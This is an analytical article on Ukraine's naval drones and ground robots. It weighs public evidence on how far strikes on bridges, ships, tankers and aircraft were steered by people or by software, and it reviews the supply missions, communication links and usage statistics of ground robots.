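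*Sea Drones in the Russia-Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics* (Clark, 2024) reports that the Russians have sunk old hulks around the supports of the Crimean Bridge, brought in more guns and jammed both GPS and Starlink around the Kerch Strait. Jamming GPS mainly hinders a drone on autopilot, while jamming Starlink hinders one steered by a remote pilot, so it is not obvious which is more likely to reach the bridge. Obstacles favour the pilot, because a preset route can include a jump over a barrier only if someone knows in advance where the weak point will be. Thirteen said that his operators look for the weakest points in the floating barriers across bay entrances and jump the drones over them at speed.

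The SBU has attacked the bridge from the water at least twice. In July 2023 it used two Sea Babies, which destroyed two spans, according to RBC-Ukraine's *1,100 kg twice* (2025). The SBU later released footage from one of these boats that ends at impact. The camera blew up with the boat, so the video was probably transmitted live, in which case the operators could have steered until impact even though the target was fixed.

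The attack of 3 June 2025 is less clear because the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) has described it differently over time. *SSU conducts new unique special operation striking Crimean Bridge for third time* credited agents who had mined the bridge's supports over several months, and did not mention drones. The first device went off at 4:44 a.m., and the agency put the explosives at 1,100 kg in TNT equivalent. Later that month its head, Vasyl Maliuk, spoke of two charges of 1,100 kg each and refused to give further details.

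The SBU first disclosed the boats' role in the Crimean bridge attack in October 2025, when it presented the new Sea Baby. Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said then that Sea Babies had carried the explosives to the desired location, and the SBU's announcement added that the explosives "were then used to blow up the supports". Maliuk has also said that the SBU approached the bridge "from underneath the water" this time, according to the agency's *The Crimean bridge is in poor condition*, which does not easily fit a surface boat.

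These versions can all be true. Boats may have brought the charges over the surface, and agents or some other device may have placed them under water. The weights are also plausible. If the charges weighed about as much as their TNT equivalent, a Sea Baby, which carries up to 2,000 kg, could have carried one, but two would have needed a second boat or a second trip. Still, the October version came at a product launch, and the SBU had an interest in giving its boats some of the credit.

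If Lukashevych's account is right, this attack differed from the ship sinkings because the boats delivered charges to the bridge and the explosion was a separate step. A person could have steered the boats the whole way and a timer set off the charges, or the boats could have followed waypoints and a person set off the charges remotely. The SBU has not said which, or how long the charges lay there. It is clear only that people chose the target months in advance.

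The Kremlin claimed the attack caused no damage, but Maliuk said the bridge now carries only trucks of up to five tons.

### The submarine at the pier

In the most likely case of a Ukrainian naval weapon steering itself all the way to its target, the target was also stationary. On 15 December 2025, the SBU used an underwater drone, the Sub Sea Baby, to attack a submarine moored in Novorossiysk. The Sub Sea Baby is not one of the boats that this reference calls sea drones, but it is a useful comparison. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a fully submerged drone cannot stream video to a pilot through Starlink.

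The analyst H I Sutton worked out from the SBU's footage that the underwater drone had to pass ships and barges, go through the harbour entrance and then turn sharply back towards the submarines. He called this "very impressive navigation" in NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine* (2025). The entrance was open and he saw no defensive fire, so the drone probably did not have to react to anything unexpected.

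Naval News' *Ukraine strikes Russian submarine with ‘Sub Sea Baby’ drone* describes the weapon as probably a kind of autonomous torpedo that follows waypoints to the target area and then steers itself to the target. It was unclear whether operators could still guide it after launch. Defense-Aerospace's *Ukrainian Underwater Drone Allegedly Damages Russian Kilo Class Submarine* notes that the SBU's statement left out the launch point, the route and the control method.

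Russia denied any damage, but satellite images taken the next day showed a 9-metre crater in the pier and the submarine sitting lower in the water, according to Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike drones from everything including Black Sea robo boats* (2026). The weapon evidently arrived close to where the SBU wanted it. If it had no pilot, people had decided to strike before it submerged, much as they would with a boat on a preset route to a bridge.

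### Do Maguras surround ships by themselves?

*Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a summary that credits the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, claims that groups of Magura boats surround a ship by themselves. But Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote something quite different in the IEEE Spectrum article.

According to Clark, three to five Maguras "likely" move autonomously to a place near the potential target. Operators can then wait for the right conditions and attack from several angles by remote control, using the boats' video feeds. The summary omitted "likely" and merged the autonomous journey with the remote-controlled attack, implying that operators only press a button. It also attributed the Magura's supposed autonomous navigation to the Sea Baby, which Clark thought was probably remote-controlled, like the Magura.

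Clark is not a primary source either. He cites no operator or engineer for this passage, and his use of "likely" suggests that he inferred it. The inference was sound, because it matches what Thirteen told NV at about the same time. But the claim about autonomous encirclement has no support from anyone who has built or operated the boats.

The mix-up may also come from a later passage in the same article, where Clark describes a proposal for defending Taiwan with sea drones that would coordinate among themselves and use recognition software to find invading ships, somewhat like a moving minefield. A hurried reader could easily have thought this described Ukraine's drones.

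In robotics, "swarm" usually means a group of machines that coordinate with each other, but in reports on the Black Sea it often just means several boats. People seem to coordinate them. A member of the Magura's development team told Ukrainska Pravda that the boats now attack in groups of more than five, with different roles and a set order of attack. In the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a “bully”* (2024), Thirteen said the first boat only has to start the fight, and it doesn't matter where it hits. The next boats have more specific tasks that depend on what has already happened to the ship.

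Some of this planning takes place on shore. According to NV, Group 13 has recruited shipbuilding specialists who study enemy ships for weak spots and simulate attacks. Someone has to update these plans once the target ship starts shooting back. By Group 13's figures, 11 of the 18 boats it used against the *Ivanovets* and the *Sergey Kotov* hit. When a boat is lost, an operator watching the attack can send another to take its place in the order of attack.

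It is unclear how many pilots such an attack needs. Ten boats making their final runs at once would need ten pilots, or software to steer some of the boats. If the boats went in one after another, a smaller crew could manage, with the autopilot holding the waiting boats in place. Attacking in turn fits the developers' talk of phases and an order of attack. A Sea Baby operator with the call sign "Scout" told Lukatsky and Gatopoulos that the crew's cohesion is probably the most important thing, which suggests that several people have to coordinate.

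### Tankers and terminal guidance

Since late 2025, the SBU has used its boats to attack tankers that carry Russian oil. On 28 November 2025, Sea Babies hit the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, which were sailing empty to Novorossiysk, but nobody died on either ship. Baird Maritime's *Ukraine hits two Russian shadow fleet tankers with drones in Black Sea* (2025) reports that an SBU official gave Reuters footage of boats speeding towards the ships before large explosions. The *Kairos* was about 28 nautical miles from the Turkish coast at the time, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* (2025).

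On 8 July 2026, a Sea Baby struck the stern of the tanker *Blue* near Yalta while Russian aircraft tried to hit the drone and failed, according to the SBU statement in RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон Sea Baby влетів у танкер "тіньового флоту" РФ у Чорному морі* (2026). About a week later, the SBU and the Ukrainian navy attacked the *Louise 1* and the *Banda*. Ambrey reported that two surface drones had struck a Panama-flagged tanker near Tuapse, which matches the *Louise 1*, according to gCaptain's *Ukraine Hit Two Large Russia-Linked Oil Tankers in Black Sea* (2026).

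None of these accounts describes how the boats navigated to their targets. The *Blue* was hit in the stern, possibly because a person aimed for the engine and rudder, but software can also aim at a stern, and a boat chasing a ship from behind tends to hit it there anyway. Not every tanker strike can be counted as evidence about sea drones. *Ukrainian Drones Hit 20 Russian Vessels in Black Sea* (Pruchnicka, 2026) reported 20 vessels hit in one night, 17 of them oil tankers, but the commander of Ukraine's drone forces did not specify what kind of drones hit them.

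Tankers would be a natural first target for terminal guidance. They are large and slow, they rarely shoot back, and merchant ships normally broadcast their positions. On the day of the attack, ship-tracking data seen by Bloomberg listed the *Banda* as "not under command", meaning it could not manoeuvre. The SBU can read the same data. As a target, a tanker that holds its course is therefore more like a bridge than like the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov*, although it can still turn or switch off its transponder.

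People would have picked the tanker off Tuapse by name, even if software had steered the drone for the last kilometre. According to Ambrey, Ukraine had previously attacked only ships under international sanctions, whereas this tanker was under Ukrainian sanctions alone. Attacking it was a change of policy, and a camera image of the hull wouldn't show whose sanctions list the ship was on.

Military Times made the most direct claim of autonomy in July 2026. It reported that pilots mainly control the Sea Baby remotely, but that the boat has "AI-assisted targeting and navigation systems" and can operate autonomously when the enemy jams its communications. The article gives no source for this, and the quoted words also appear in the OECD's AI-generated database entry from 2025, so Military Times may only be repeating an earlier account. Operating autonomously could also just mean that the boat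 keeps following its waypoints under jamming, which doesn't require it to be able to find a ship.

Thirteen's remark in December 2025 that target search is "part operator, part AI" is better evidence, because he runs the boats. But searching comes before the attack, and software can mark a possible ship on an operator's screen without steering the boat towards it. He also spoke for HUR and declined to comment on the tanker strikes, so his remark is weak evidence about the Sea Baby.

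There is no good public evidence that an explosive sea drone has used terminal guidance in a strike, but one may still have done so. Small Ukrainian aerial drones already steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, and a ship is bigger and slower than most of their targets. Jamming gives both services a strong reason to use the same technique at sea, and a boat has plenty of room for the computer. It would be surprising if neither had at least tested it. A crew's account of a boat that lost its link and still hit a turning ship would be much more convincing than further announcements about artificial intelligence.

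## Sea drones that carry missiles, guns and aircraft

Ukrainian sea drones fired on Russian helicopters twice in December 2024. Sea Babies used machine guns in Kerch Bay on the 6th, and Maguras used missiles off western Crimea on the 31st. Unlike an explosive boat, which has to reach its target, a boat armed with guns or missiles only has to get within range. A person then has to find the target through a separate sight and decide whether to fire, and the boat can return home if they decide not to.

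### Missiles against helicopters and jets

Russian forces had begun sending helicopters to find and intercept sea drones before they reached their targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drone Shoots Down Helicopter With Surface-to-Air Missile*. Ukraine responded by arming sea drones with machine guns and missiles. The Magura V6 carried a machine-gun turret on a catamaran-style hull, which Ukrainska Pravda described as steadier and so better for accurate short bursts. By early May 2024, some Magura V5s had two missile launch rails pointing up and forward, as The Aviationist's *Ukrainian Surface Drone Equipped with R-73 Air-to-Air Missiles Shot Down Russian Mi-8* (2024) noted. That same month, a sea drone fired at a Mi-8 transport helicopter and missed, and the helicopter knocked out the boat. Overt Defense's *Ukrainian ‘Group 13’ Destroy Air Target With Magura V5 Drone*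 (2024) identified the boat as a Sea Baby.

The attack on 31 December took place near Cape Tarkhankut, at the western end of Crimea. Thirteen called it a planned operation in which his unit was "specifically hunting for air targets", according to The Week's *'They didn't even realise we hit them'*. HUR first claimed it had destroyed one helicopter and damaged another. Two days later it claimed it had destroyed two and damaged a third, according to Avionews (2025). HUR also released a radio intercept in which a pilot mentions a launch from the water. The intercept supports the claim that a boat fired, but HUR chose which recording to release, and the recording doesn't establish how many helicopters were destroyed or damaged.

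The missile was an R-73, a heat-seeking Soviet design from 1984. Its seeker covers only a narrow patch of sky at any moment, and the operator has to keep the helicopter inside that patch until the seeker locks on. Espreso pointed out that this is much harder on a moving boat than on land. HUR's video shows a sight with its own thermal camera and a display that indicates when the system has acquired the target. Rozouvan's *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM* includes a frame with a helicopter in the boat's cross-hairs.

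A person very likely decided on each launch, although none of these accounts mentions anyone pressing a launch button. A display that shows a target lock is mainly useful to someone waiting to fire, and Thirteen described the attack as something his people did.

After launch, the missile steers itself. If it averages 500 metres a second (an assumption, since the speed depends on the shot), it covers 3 km in six seconds. In that time its electronics have to distinguish the helicopter's engines from other sources of heat. Thirteen recalled that the first crew released "air traps" in confusion, presumably flares, which burn hot to draw such missiles away. The seeker cannot tell a Russian Mi-8 from a Ukrainian one, and both countries fly them, so whoever fired had to determine whose helicopter it was before launch.

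On 2 May 2025, Group 13 attacked Russian fighter jets. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of HUR, said that three Magura V7s took part and that two of them fired, shooting down two Su-30s, according to The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025). The first loss is well supported by video and by acknowledgements on Russian Telegram channels. One Russian commentator placed it about 50 km west of Novorossiysk and complained that the Ukrainians had "lured it out and caught it", which suggests that people planned the ambush well before any seeker locked on. Budanov said there were no images of the second shot, so the claim of a second loss depends on HUR's word.

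The reports also differ on which missile was used. Early accounts named the R-73. Plunkett's *Ukrainian unmanned surface vessels down Russian fast jets* gave the American AIM-9M, and in June Budanov said it was the newer AIM-9X, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Magura V7 Drones Used AIM-9X Missiles to Destroy Russian Su-30 Jet*. The type of missile affects how much the operator has to do. With an AIM-9M on fixed rails, the boat has to point almost straight at the jet. An AIM-9X can lock on to an aircraft well off to the side, and its later version can do so after launch. An operator using lock-on after launch would fire towards a part of the sky and leave the missile to find the jet. Nobody has reported a Magura doing this, but it would shift target selection from the operator to the missile without any change to the boat.

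### What the Sea Baby's gun can do by itself

Hitting a target with a gun takes four steps. Detecting is noticing an object in the camera image, and recognition software adds a label such as "helicopter". Tracking is following that object from one frame to the next. Aiming is pointing the barrel at the place where the bullet and the target will meet. Firing releases the round. Software can detect and track without aiming or firing, as a phone camera does with faces.

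People need help aiming a gun at sea. If the boat rolls by one degree, the point of aim a kilometre away moves by about 17 metres. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes a second or so to travel that kilometre, and a helicopter at 200 km/h flies more than 50 metres in that time. A gyro-stabilised mount cancels the roll, and a ballistic program calculates how far ahead of the target to aim.

The SBU had claimed automatic targeting for its sea drones well before it showed its new Sea Babies in October 2025. After a fight with helicopters on 6 December 2024, it said the boats' machine guns had "ballistic programs for automatic targeting and auto-acquisition", but did not mention artificial intelligence. It also cited radio intercepts about dead and wounded aboard the helicopters.

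Ten months later, the SSU said the new gun mount had "auto-capture and target recognition", or "automatic target acquisition and recognition" in Militarnyi's wording. At a demonstration of boats that crews operate from a van, General Lukashevych told Lukatsky and Gatopoulos about AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting. Remote operation is compatible with such software, because a person can drive the boat and work the gun from shore while the software marks objects and keeps the sight on them.

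"Auto-capture" is probably a literal translation of a Ukrainian term that usually means locking on to a target, often after an operator has picked it out, rather than searching for one. On that reading, the SBU has claimed that its software can recognise objects, track them and aim, but not that the gun fires by itself. Dee's *Ukraine unveils new generation of Sea Baby USVs* describes the gun as a remote weapon station and attributes the recognition system to the SBU. Naval News' *Ukraine unveils Sea Baby USV armed with rockets and machine gun* describes it as remote-controlled. The two articles give different calibres, 14.5 and 12.7 mm, so a single word in either is weak evidence.

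The friend-or-foe claim is the hardest to believe as stated. Military identification systems normally send a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. A camera alone can recognise a Mi-8 but can't always tell whose it is. Small attack boats are no easier, since some of Russia's closely resemble the early Maguras. Lukashevych did not explain how the Sea Baby tells them apart. It may also have a radio system, or its software may compare the objects it detects with the known positions of Ukrainian boats.

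HUR has made the similar but smaller claim that the basic Magura V5 has automatic target tracking, according to Levytska (2026) in *Magura drone carriers struck Russian radar assets in occupied Crimea*. That could mean only that a camera stays on an object while the boat bounces. The most detailed public description of a gun from the Magura maker's group is of the Predator, a turret that uses cameras and lasers to detect a target and compute its distance, speed and trajectory. It hit an aerial drone and an uncrewed boat in a trial on a NATO country's frigate, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO warship destroys drones with new Ukrainian weapon*. The company put its success rate at up to 90 per cent against drones within 200 metres. The Predator shows that a related company can automate every step before firing, though nobody has reported one on a Magura.

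Outsiders have seen only a stabilised gun on the Sea Baby. The SBU claims that the gun also recognises and tracks targets and aims automatically, all of which is plausible. An operator most likely fires it, since nobody has suggested otherwise.

The second new Sea Baby carries ten unguided Grad rockets. Lukashevych wants to use such boats from outside the range of enemy fire. A standard Grad reaches about 20 km, several times further than the boat's low-mounted camera can see. At long range, a human operator would still decide whether to fire, but would be aiming at a map position that someone else supplied, with little help from the boat's own sensors.

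### Aircraft launched from boats

A boat that launches aircraft may need two operators, one for the boat and one for the aircraft. The aircraft's pilot usually has more influence over who gets hit.

Sea drones carrying FPV drones struck the ports of Tuapse and Novorossiysk in September 2025, according to *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* (Livingstone, 2026). Some of these FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which protects their link to the boat from radio jamming. If the pilot is on shore, though, the video still has to travel from the boat by satellite or radio, and jamming that link would cut off the pilot's video. Livingstone also cites Russian accounts of Sea Babies near the Kinburn Spit with six to eight FPV drones in side compartments that open during an attack.

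In late July 2026, Group 13 launched FPV drones from Maguras and hit two pieces of Russian radar equipment in Crimea, the command vehicle of a Podlyot radar and a Parol-4 interrogator. The interrogator sends the coded query in Russia's friend-or-foe system. HUR announced the strikes on 3 August, but Levytska's report of its statement does not identify the pilots or the link they used.

A pilot probably flew each drone through its camera, as is normal for FPV drones. The choice of a command vehicle fits a pilot picking the target on camera, although it could also have been chosen using coordinates from a satellite photo. If the boat and the drones were linked by radio, the link would have been weakest as each drone descended to its target. With an antenna one metre above the sea, the boat can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 45 km away, but only from about 13 km once the drone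 has dropped to 5 metres, and less if a hill or building stands between them. Terminal guidance would be most useful during this descent, but HUR has not said whether these drones had it.

It is clear in one case who piloted an interceptor drone, a type that rams other drones in the air. On 19 April 2026, the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets announced that its Sting interceptor had shot down a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, after taking off from a boat for the first time. Rozouvan reported that an operator from the 412th, a Ukrainian drone unit, piloted the Sting. The company did not say which boat or communications link was used. It later said HUR had been using Stings from Maguras for "a long time".

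The 18 Sting interceptors on the new MV11 take off vertically from separate boxes, according to Sutton. Flying them all at once would take 18 pilots and 18 video feeds. The MV11 surely handles more than the three streams of the 2022 boat, but maintaining 18 good connections from the middle of the sea would be difficult. The crew can launch a few interceptors at a time, or software can do some of the flying. Using software will become very attractive against a large raid.

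Sea drones can also deliver ground robots. On 14 July 2026, a Ukrainian unit used a naval drone to land an armed ground robot on the Kinburn Spit, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Navy just showed the Barracuda sea drone leading a three-drone strike*.

### The first fight between drone boats

On 12 September 2026, the Ukrainian navy announced that one of its drone boats had sunk a Russian one in what it called the first battle between uncrewed boats (NV, *Ukraine’s Sargan destroys Russian drone boat in first-ever naval drone battle*, 2026). The Ukrainian boat was a Sargan-3000, a different type from the Magura and Sea Baby. The Russian boat was a Zafir, a small, fast boat that probably carried an explosive charge for ramming. Sutton's *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (2026) reported that the Sargan sank it with a 12.7 mm machine gun.

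HUR supplied the intelligence that led the Sargan to the Russian boat, so people made at least the broad choice of target before the gun was used. The gun was on a Protector mount from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, whose *Sea PROTECTOR RS4* describes it as a "remote weapon system". Kongsberg also offers simulators in which operators practise decision-making, according to its *Evolving through experience*. This is much better evidence that a person fires the gun than exists for the Sea Baby's gun, though it describes the product in general and not what the crew did that day.

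TechRadar's headline nevertheless referred to "two autonomous naval drones", though it also credited a "remote weapon turret". Nothing in *Ukraine's Sargan-3000 turned a remote weapon turret into the key weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) suggests that software on either boat made the decision to fight. The Russian boat very likely had an operator as well. According to Sutton, Russia flies Shahed-type drones alongside its boats as radio relays so that crews can control the boats from further away.

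In October a Sargan shot down one of these aircraft, a Shahed that its Russian operator was steering by radio. *Sea drone vs. air drone* (Vivdych, 2026) described this as "operator against operator", which also fits the September fight. The gun is useful against Shaheds at sea, perhaps because shooting down one that is relaying signals to Russian boats may cut the boats off from their crews.

A Ukrainian boat had fired a gun at a surface target before the September fight. In April 2026, a video of an attack on an offshore rig showed a machine gun firing from a floating platform, probably a Sargan-3000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine unleashes machine gun-toting drones into the Black Sea*. A rig is a far easier target than a boat built to dodge, and the operator has plenty of time to look at it.

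### Does a separate weapon give people more control?

So far, guns and missiles have probably reduced the pressure on sea drone pilots to attack, mainly because a boat can leave without firing and be used again. A Magura V5 that has spent two days hunting may not have the fuel to come home, which gives its pilot a strong reason to hit something. One Sea Baby fought aircraft in December 2024, returned badly damaged, and had covered more than 4,000 km over several missions by the time the SBU gave it to a museum, according to the agency's *Legendary Sea Baby drone handed over to Museum*.

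Missiles can deter helicopters even without being fired. Thirteen said in May 2025 that the Russians stopped using helicopters as soon as they saw missile-armed boats, according to Militarnyi's *Russia has no significant capabilities to use naval drones*. He has every reason to praise his own weapon, but his claim is more credible because he also said that fighter jets remained active.

The separate decision to fire also tends to come closer to the moment of impact than the decision to send a drone on a preset run at a bridge. A person who launches a missile at a helicopter decides a few seconds before the hit, with the helicopter in view. Nobody can call the missile back, but the situation has little time to change.

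Aircraft leave an operator little time to decide. An operator steering an explosive boat at a ship has minutes to turn away, but a jet at 900 km/h covers 3 km in 12 seconds. If the software has already labelled the jet "hostile", the operator can refuse to fire but can hardly check the label. In practice the software would then have chosen the target, even though a person pressed the button. When the target is a slow ship and the operator has a few minutes to check, the same software could make a mistake less likely, for example by warning that the supposed warship looks like a trawler.

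The number of boats each crew handles will also matter. Lukashevych told RBC-Ukraine's *Drone that changed naval warfare* (2025) that the SBU's control system can coordinate dozens of drones at once, and that his people "fight almost like in a computer game". He did not say how many operators that takes. Two people in a van could watch one gun closely, but with twenty guns they would mostly be approving whatever the software showed them.

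This seems likely to happen first with interceptors, because Shaheds come in large numbers and a single boat can carry 18 Stings. It would also do the least harm there, since nobody is aboard a Shahed. The Sea Baby's gun is a more serious case, because its reported targets include crewed helicopters and the SBU has not made clear what operators still have to do before the gun fires.

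## How ground robots are driven by remote control

Software can steer a Magura across most of the Black Sea, but a person usually drives a ground robot the whole way. The two kinds of vehicle carry similar cameras and some of the same satellite terminals, and differ most in the surface they travel on.

### A decision every few metres

A boat on open water can hold one heading for an hour, but a robot crossing a field may have to go around a crater and then, a few metres later, a fallen tree. Assuming the driver has to make a decision every five metres, a robot moving at a fast walking pace of about 6 km/h requires one every three seconds, or 2,400 over a 12 km trip. A paved road requires far fewer.

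A Washington Monthly reporter spent a night with NC-13, a strike unit of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. The magazine lists mud, snow, craters and abandoned vehicles among the hazards for ground robots. Another is the fibre-optic cable that aerial drones leave tangled across the front. Some of these hazards would be minor for a crew that could climb out and push, but a robot that sinks into mud several kilometres from the nearest mechanic may be effectively lost.

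The driver also has a poor view. NC-13's small explosive robots are about 60 cm tall, and their cameras are at poppy height. From six metres away, a camera that low can see only the top 10 cm of the far side of a metre-wide hole. A deep crater and a shallow rut therefore look much alike until the robot is nearly in one, and tall grass can hide both.

More cameras don't necessarily solve this. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, drove a Talon robot in Afghanistan in 2013 and described the work for the Modern War Institute. He once spent nearly forty minutes moving it down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of the robot's four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit, so every few metres he stopped, switched between the images and tried to work out the shape of the ground. Ukrainian drivers cover much longer distances and can't stop that often, because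 a robot standing in the open is an easy target.

The route also changes between trips. Shells leave new craters, rain turns a firm track into mud, and either side may lay mines on a path that was clear the day before. Trenches at the destination can also be hard to drive through, because most were dug for people. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will have to become wider and smoother for robots to move through them safely.

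Finally, hills, trees and buildings block radio signals on land, while at sea only the waves and the curve of the Earth come between two antennas. Rivero's robot regularly lost contact when it went behind a building or into a ditch, and this was the most common reason his team's missions failed. Someone then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

### A supply run from loading to return

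*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how trucks bring ammunition, food and building materials to distribution points in the rear. Pickups take the loads further forward, then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles do, and finally soldiers carry them on foot. The load gets smaller with each transfer, and each transfer gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to notice. Ground robots replace the last and most dangerous part of this chain. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, a robot can carry up to about 200 kg per trip.

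Reporters have followed attack runs more closely than supply runs, but the planning and driving should be similar because the robots cross the same kind of ground. On the night Washington Monthly described, NC-13 sent three explosive robots towards a Russian bunker. The operators plotted the route themselves, using satellite images taken in daylight. "You need to anticipate everything," their commander, call sign Vladika, said of the preparation. It takes much longer than for an FPV drone.

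The team had five people for three robots: a mission commander, a navigator and one operator per vehicle. The commander called out the turns, and the operators made them with small joysticks and worked out how to get past obstacles such as puddles. The target was about 50 km from the command centre, and a technician said the crew could have driven the robots from New York.

The crew had no live aerial video for most of the trip. The robots set off by midnight, and until sunrise just after 4 a.m. the crew had only the robots' grainy night cameras and aerial footage from a day or two earlier. After sunrise, an accompanying drone provided live video, which let the crew steer around what they took to be mines and around Russian FPV drones waiting on the ground for something to pass. But daylight also helped the Russians, and the commander had wanted to arrive earlier.

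The robots were a few kilometres from the bunker when the first operator saw something he didn't like at a tree line and backed his robot up, bringing it closer to the others. A single Russian drone then destroyed two of the robots, and their explosion destroyed the third.

According to the Modern War Institute, Russian drones destroy most of the robots that Ukraine loses. The danger is greatest in the "kill zone", a strip about 30 km wide along the front where drones can attack almost anything they find. Crews make the losses worse when they keep using the same route, because a Russian pilot would then hardly need to search for the robots. Andriy Kushnerov of the 108th battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, said he had seen crews deliver supplies along one route for half a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*.

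Unlike a robot that explodes at its target, a supply robot has to come back, sometimes with a wounded soldier. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for a normal vehicle and sent a Bizon robot to fetch a casualty. Bidochko reports that it travelled about 12 km each way and that the round trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone struck the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. It averaged 2 km/h, including any time spent waiting or loading. The 56 km evacuation in Kuzio's survey averaged 16 km/h, so a driver's time at the controls is hard to predict from distance alone.

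### Radio, relays, satellites and cable

A direct radio link needs no outside company and responds quickly, but its range is short near the ground. With one antenna a metre up on the robot and another on a ten-metre mast, the radio horizon is about 17 km away over perfectly flat land. Trees and hills can make the range much shorter. When NC-13's gun robot held a frontline position for 45 days, its operators controlled it by radio from a shelter only 4 km behind the line.

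The other weakness of radio is jamming, which can come from Ukrainian as well as Russian equipment. The Modern War Institute also blames "electronic fratricide", in which Ukraine's own equipment disrupts its robots. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that some foreign-made robots lost radio control when a friendly drone flew nearby, and that antennas shook loose.

An airborne relay, which the Magura can also use, carries the signal over hills and trees. From 100 metres up, it has a radio line of sight to robots up to about 45 km away over flat ground. But a small battery-powered drone can typically stay up for only about half an hour, and NC-13's robots had been travelling for five hours when they were hit. The crew would have had to keep replacing the relay, and the Russians could try to jam or shoot down each one. Some units instead use a second ground robot as the relay, which can stay in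 place much longer, but hills and trees can then block the signal again.

Satellite terminals remove the limit on distance, and Starlink has become the army's standard way of driving robots from far away. A hill between the robot and its driver doesn't block the link as long as the terminal has a clear view of the sky, which it may lose under trees or beside a wall. The Modern War Institute reports that data rates can be as low as 10 megabits per second, which it considers too little for good video. That would normally be enough for one HD stream, so the problem may be the upload speed, which is usually much lower, or the number of cameras. As with sea drones, the link also depends on SpaceX providing service.

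A fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming and can carry clear video. But the robot cannot go further than its cable reaches, and the cable may snag on debris or break when a vehicle drives over it.

Ukrainian crews use all four, depending on the distance, the terrain and the jamming. Several links on one robot help only if they fail for different reasons. A second radio, for example, helps little if the same hill blocks both signals.

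### What the numbers count

Ukrainian industry delivered about 2,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. The Ministry of Defence planned to contract 25,000 more in the first half of 2026. LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* calls this twice the total for 2025, which would make that total 12,500, not 15,000. One of the 2025 totals may leave out robots that units and volunteers bought for themselves.

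The ministry fell behind its plan, partly because of a dispute over VAT. By mid-May, units had ordered over 3,000 robots through the military's online marketplace and received a little over 1,000, not counting those they bought directly. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 in the first seven months of the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. That is close to the original target, a month late, but the figure counts orders, and some of the robots will have arrived much later.

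The monthly totals cover only supply and evacuation missions. They count trips rather than robots, and a robot that survives can make many trips. Ukrinform gives 9,072 missions for March 2026 and 25,136 for August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) points out that the latest total, 31,398 for October, is more than four times January's 7,511. October's total averages one mission every 85 seconds.

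Much of the early growth came from more units taking part. Euromaidan Press reports that the number of units using robots rose from 117 to 230 in the first half of the year. Dividing January's missions by 117 gives 64 per unit, and dividing May's 14,059 by 230 gives 61, so the average unit was no busier in May than in January.

Some of these units had probably used robots before. Units have been able to report such missions in the military's DELTA system only since the end of 2025, so one that started reporting in March would look like a new user. It is also hard to believe that real trips nearly doubled by May, because Kushnerov told LB.ua that his unit had gone four or five months without new robots and that "everyone has this problem". The growth since then seems more likely to be real, because missions more than doubled again between May and October and the orders had picked up.

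### Mostly supplies and casualties

According to Bidochko, about 95 per cent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. The remaining 3 per cent or so is presumably engineering work such as laying mines. The brigade was one of the first to use robots in combat, so the combat share may be lower elsewhere. Khartiia, the corps that carried out Ukraine's first fully robotic assault, also calls logistics the most important role, though Bidochko gives no percentage for that corps.

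The national totals leave out combat, so they can't be used to confirm this split. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* does mention "dozens" of assault missions by robots with gun turrets, compared with more than 111,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first eight months of 2026. Even several hundred assaults would be well under 1 per cent of that total.

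The Modern War Institute reports that robots carry 80 per cent of military supplies for the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90 per cent for the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. Viktor Pavlov, call sign "Stark", who founded the robot school of the brigade's parent corps, told LB.ua that robots now handle all of the brigade's logistics. He also estimated that robots meet only about 10 per cent of the need for supply and evacuation, apparently across the whole army. These figures are compatible if a few well-equipped units account for most of the robots' work. Kushnerov thinks only about 10 of roughly 100 brigades make the best use of their robots.

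The tonnage suggests the same. Bidochko reports that the brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. At 200 kg a trip, 300 tons would take 1,500 trips, or about a fifth of all the missions logged in Ukraine that month. That seems high for one brigade, even one that came first in the ministry's ranking for March. It may have used some larger robots, or not logged every trip.

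### How many robots get through

NC-13 says that 75 per cent of the robots it sends into the kill zone reach their targets and complete their missions. This is the clearest success rate available because it covers every robot sent, but it is the unit's own figure, given without the number of missions. It also comes from a strike unit, whose robots drive all the way to Russian positions.

The three robots travelled 30 metres apart and so shared the same dangers, and a single drone caused all three to fail that night. This made a joint failure more likely than it would have been if each robot had a separate one-in-four chance of failing, in which case all three would fail on only one mission in 64.

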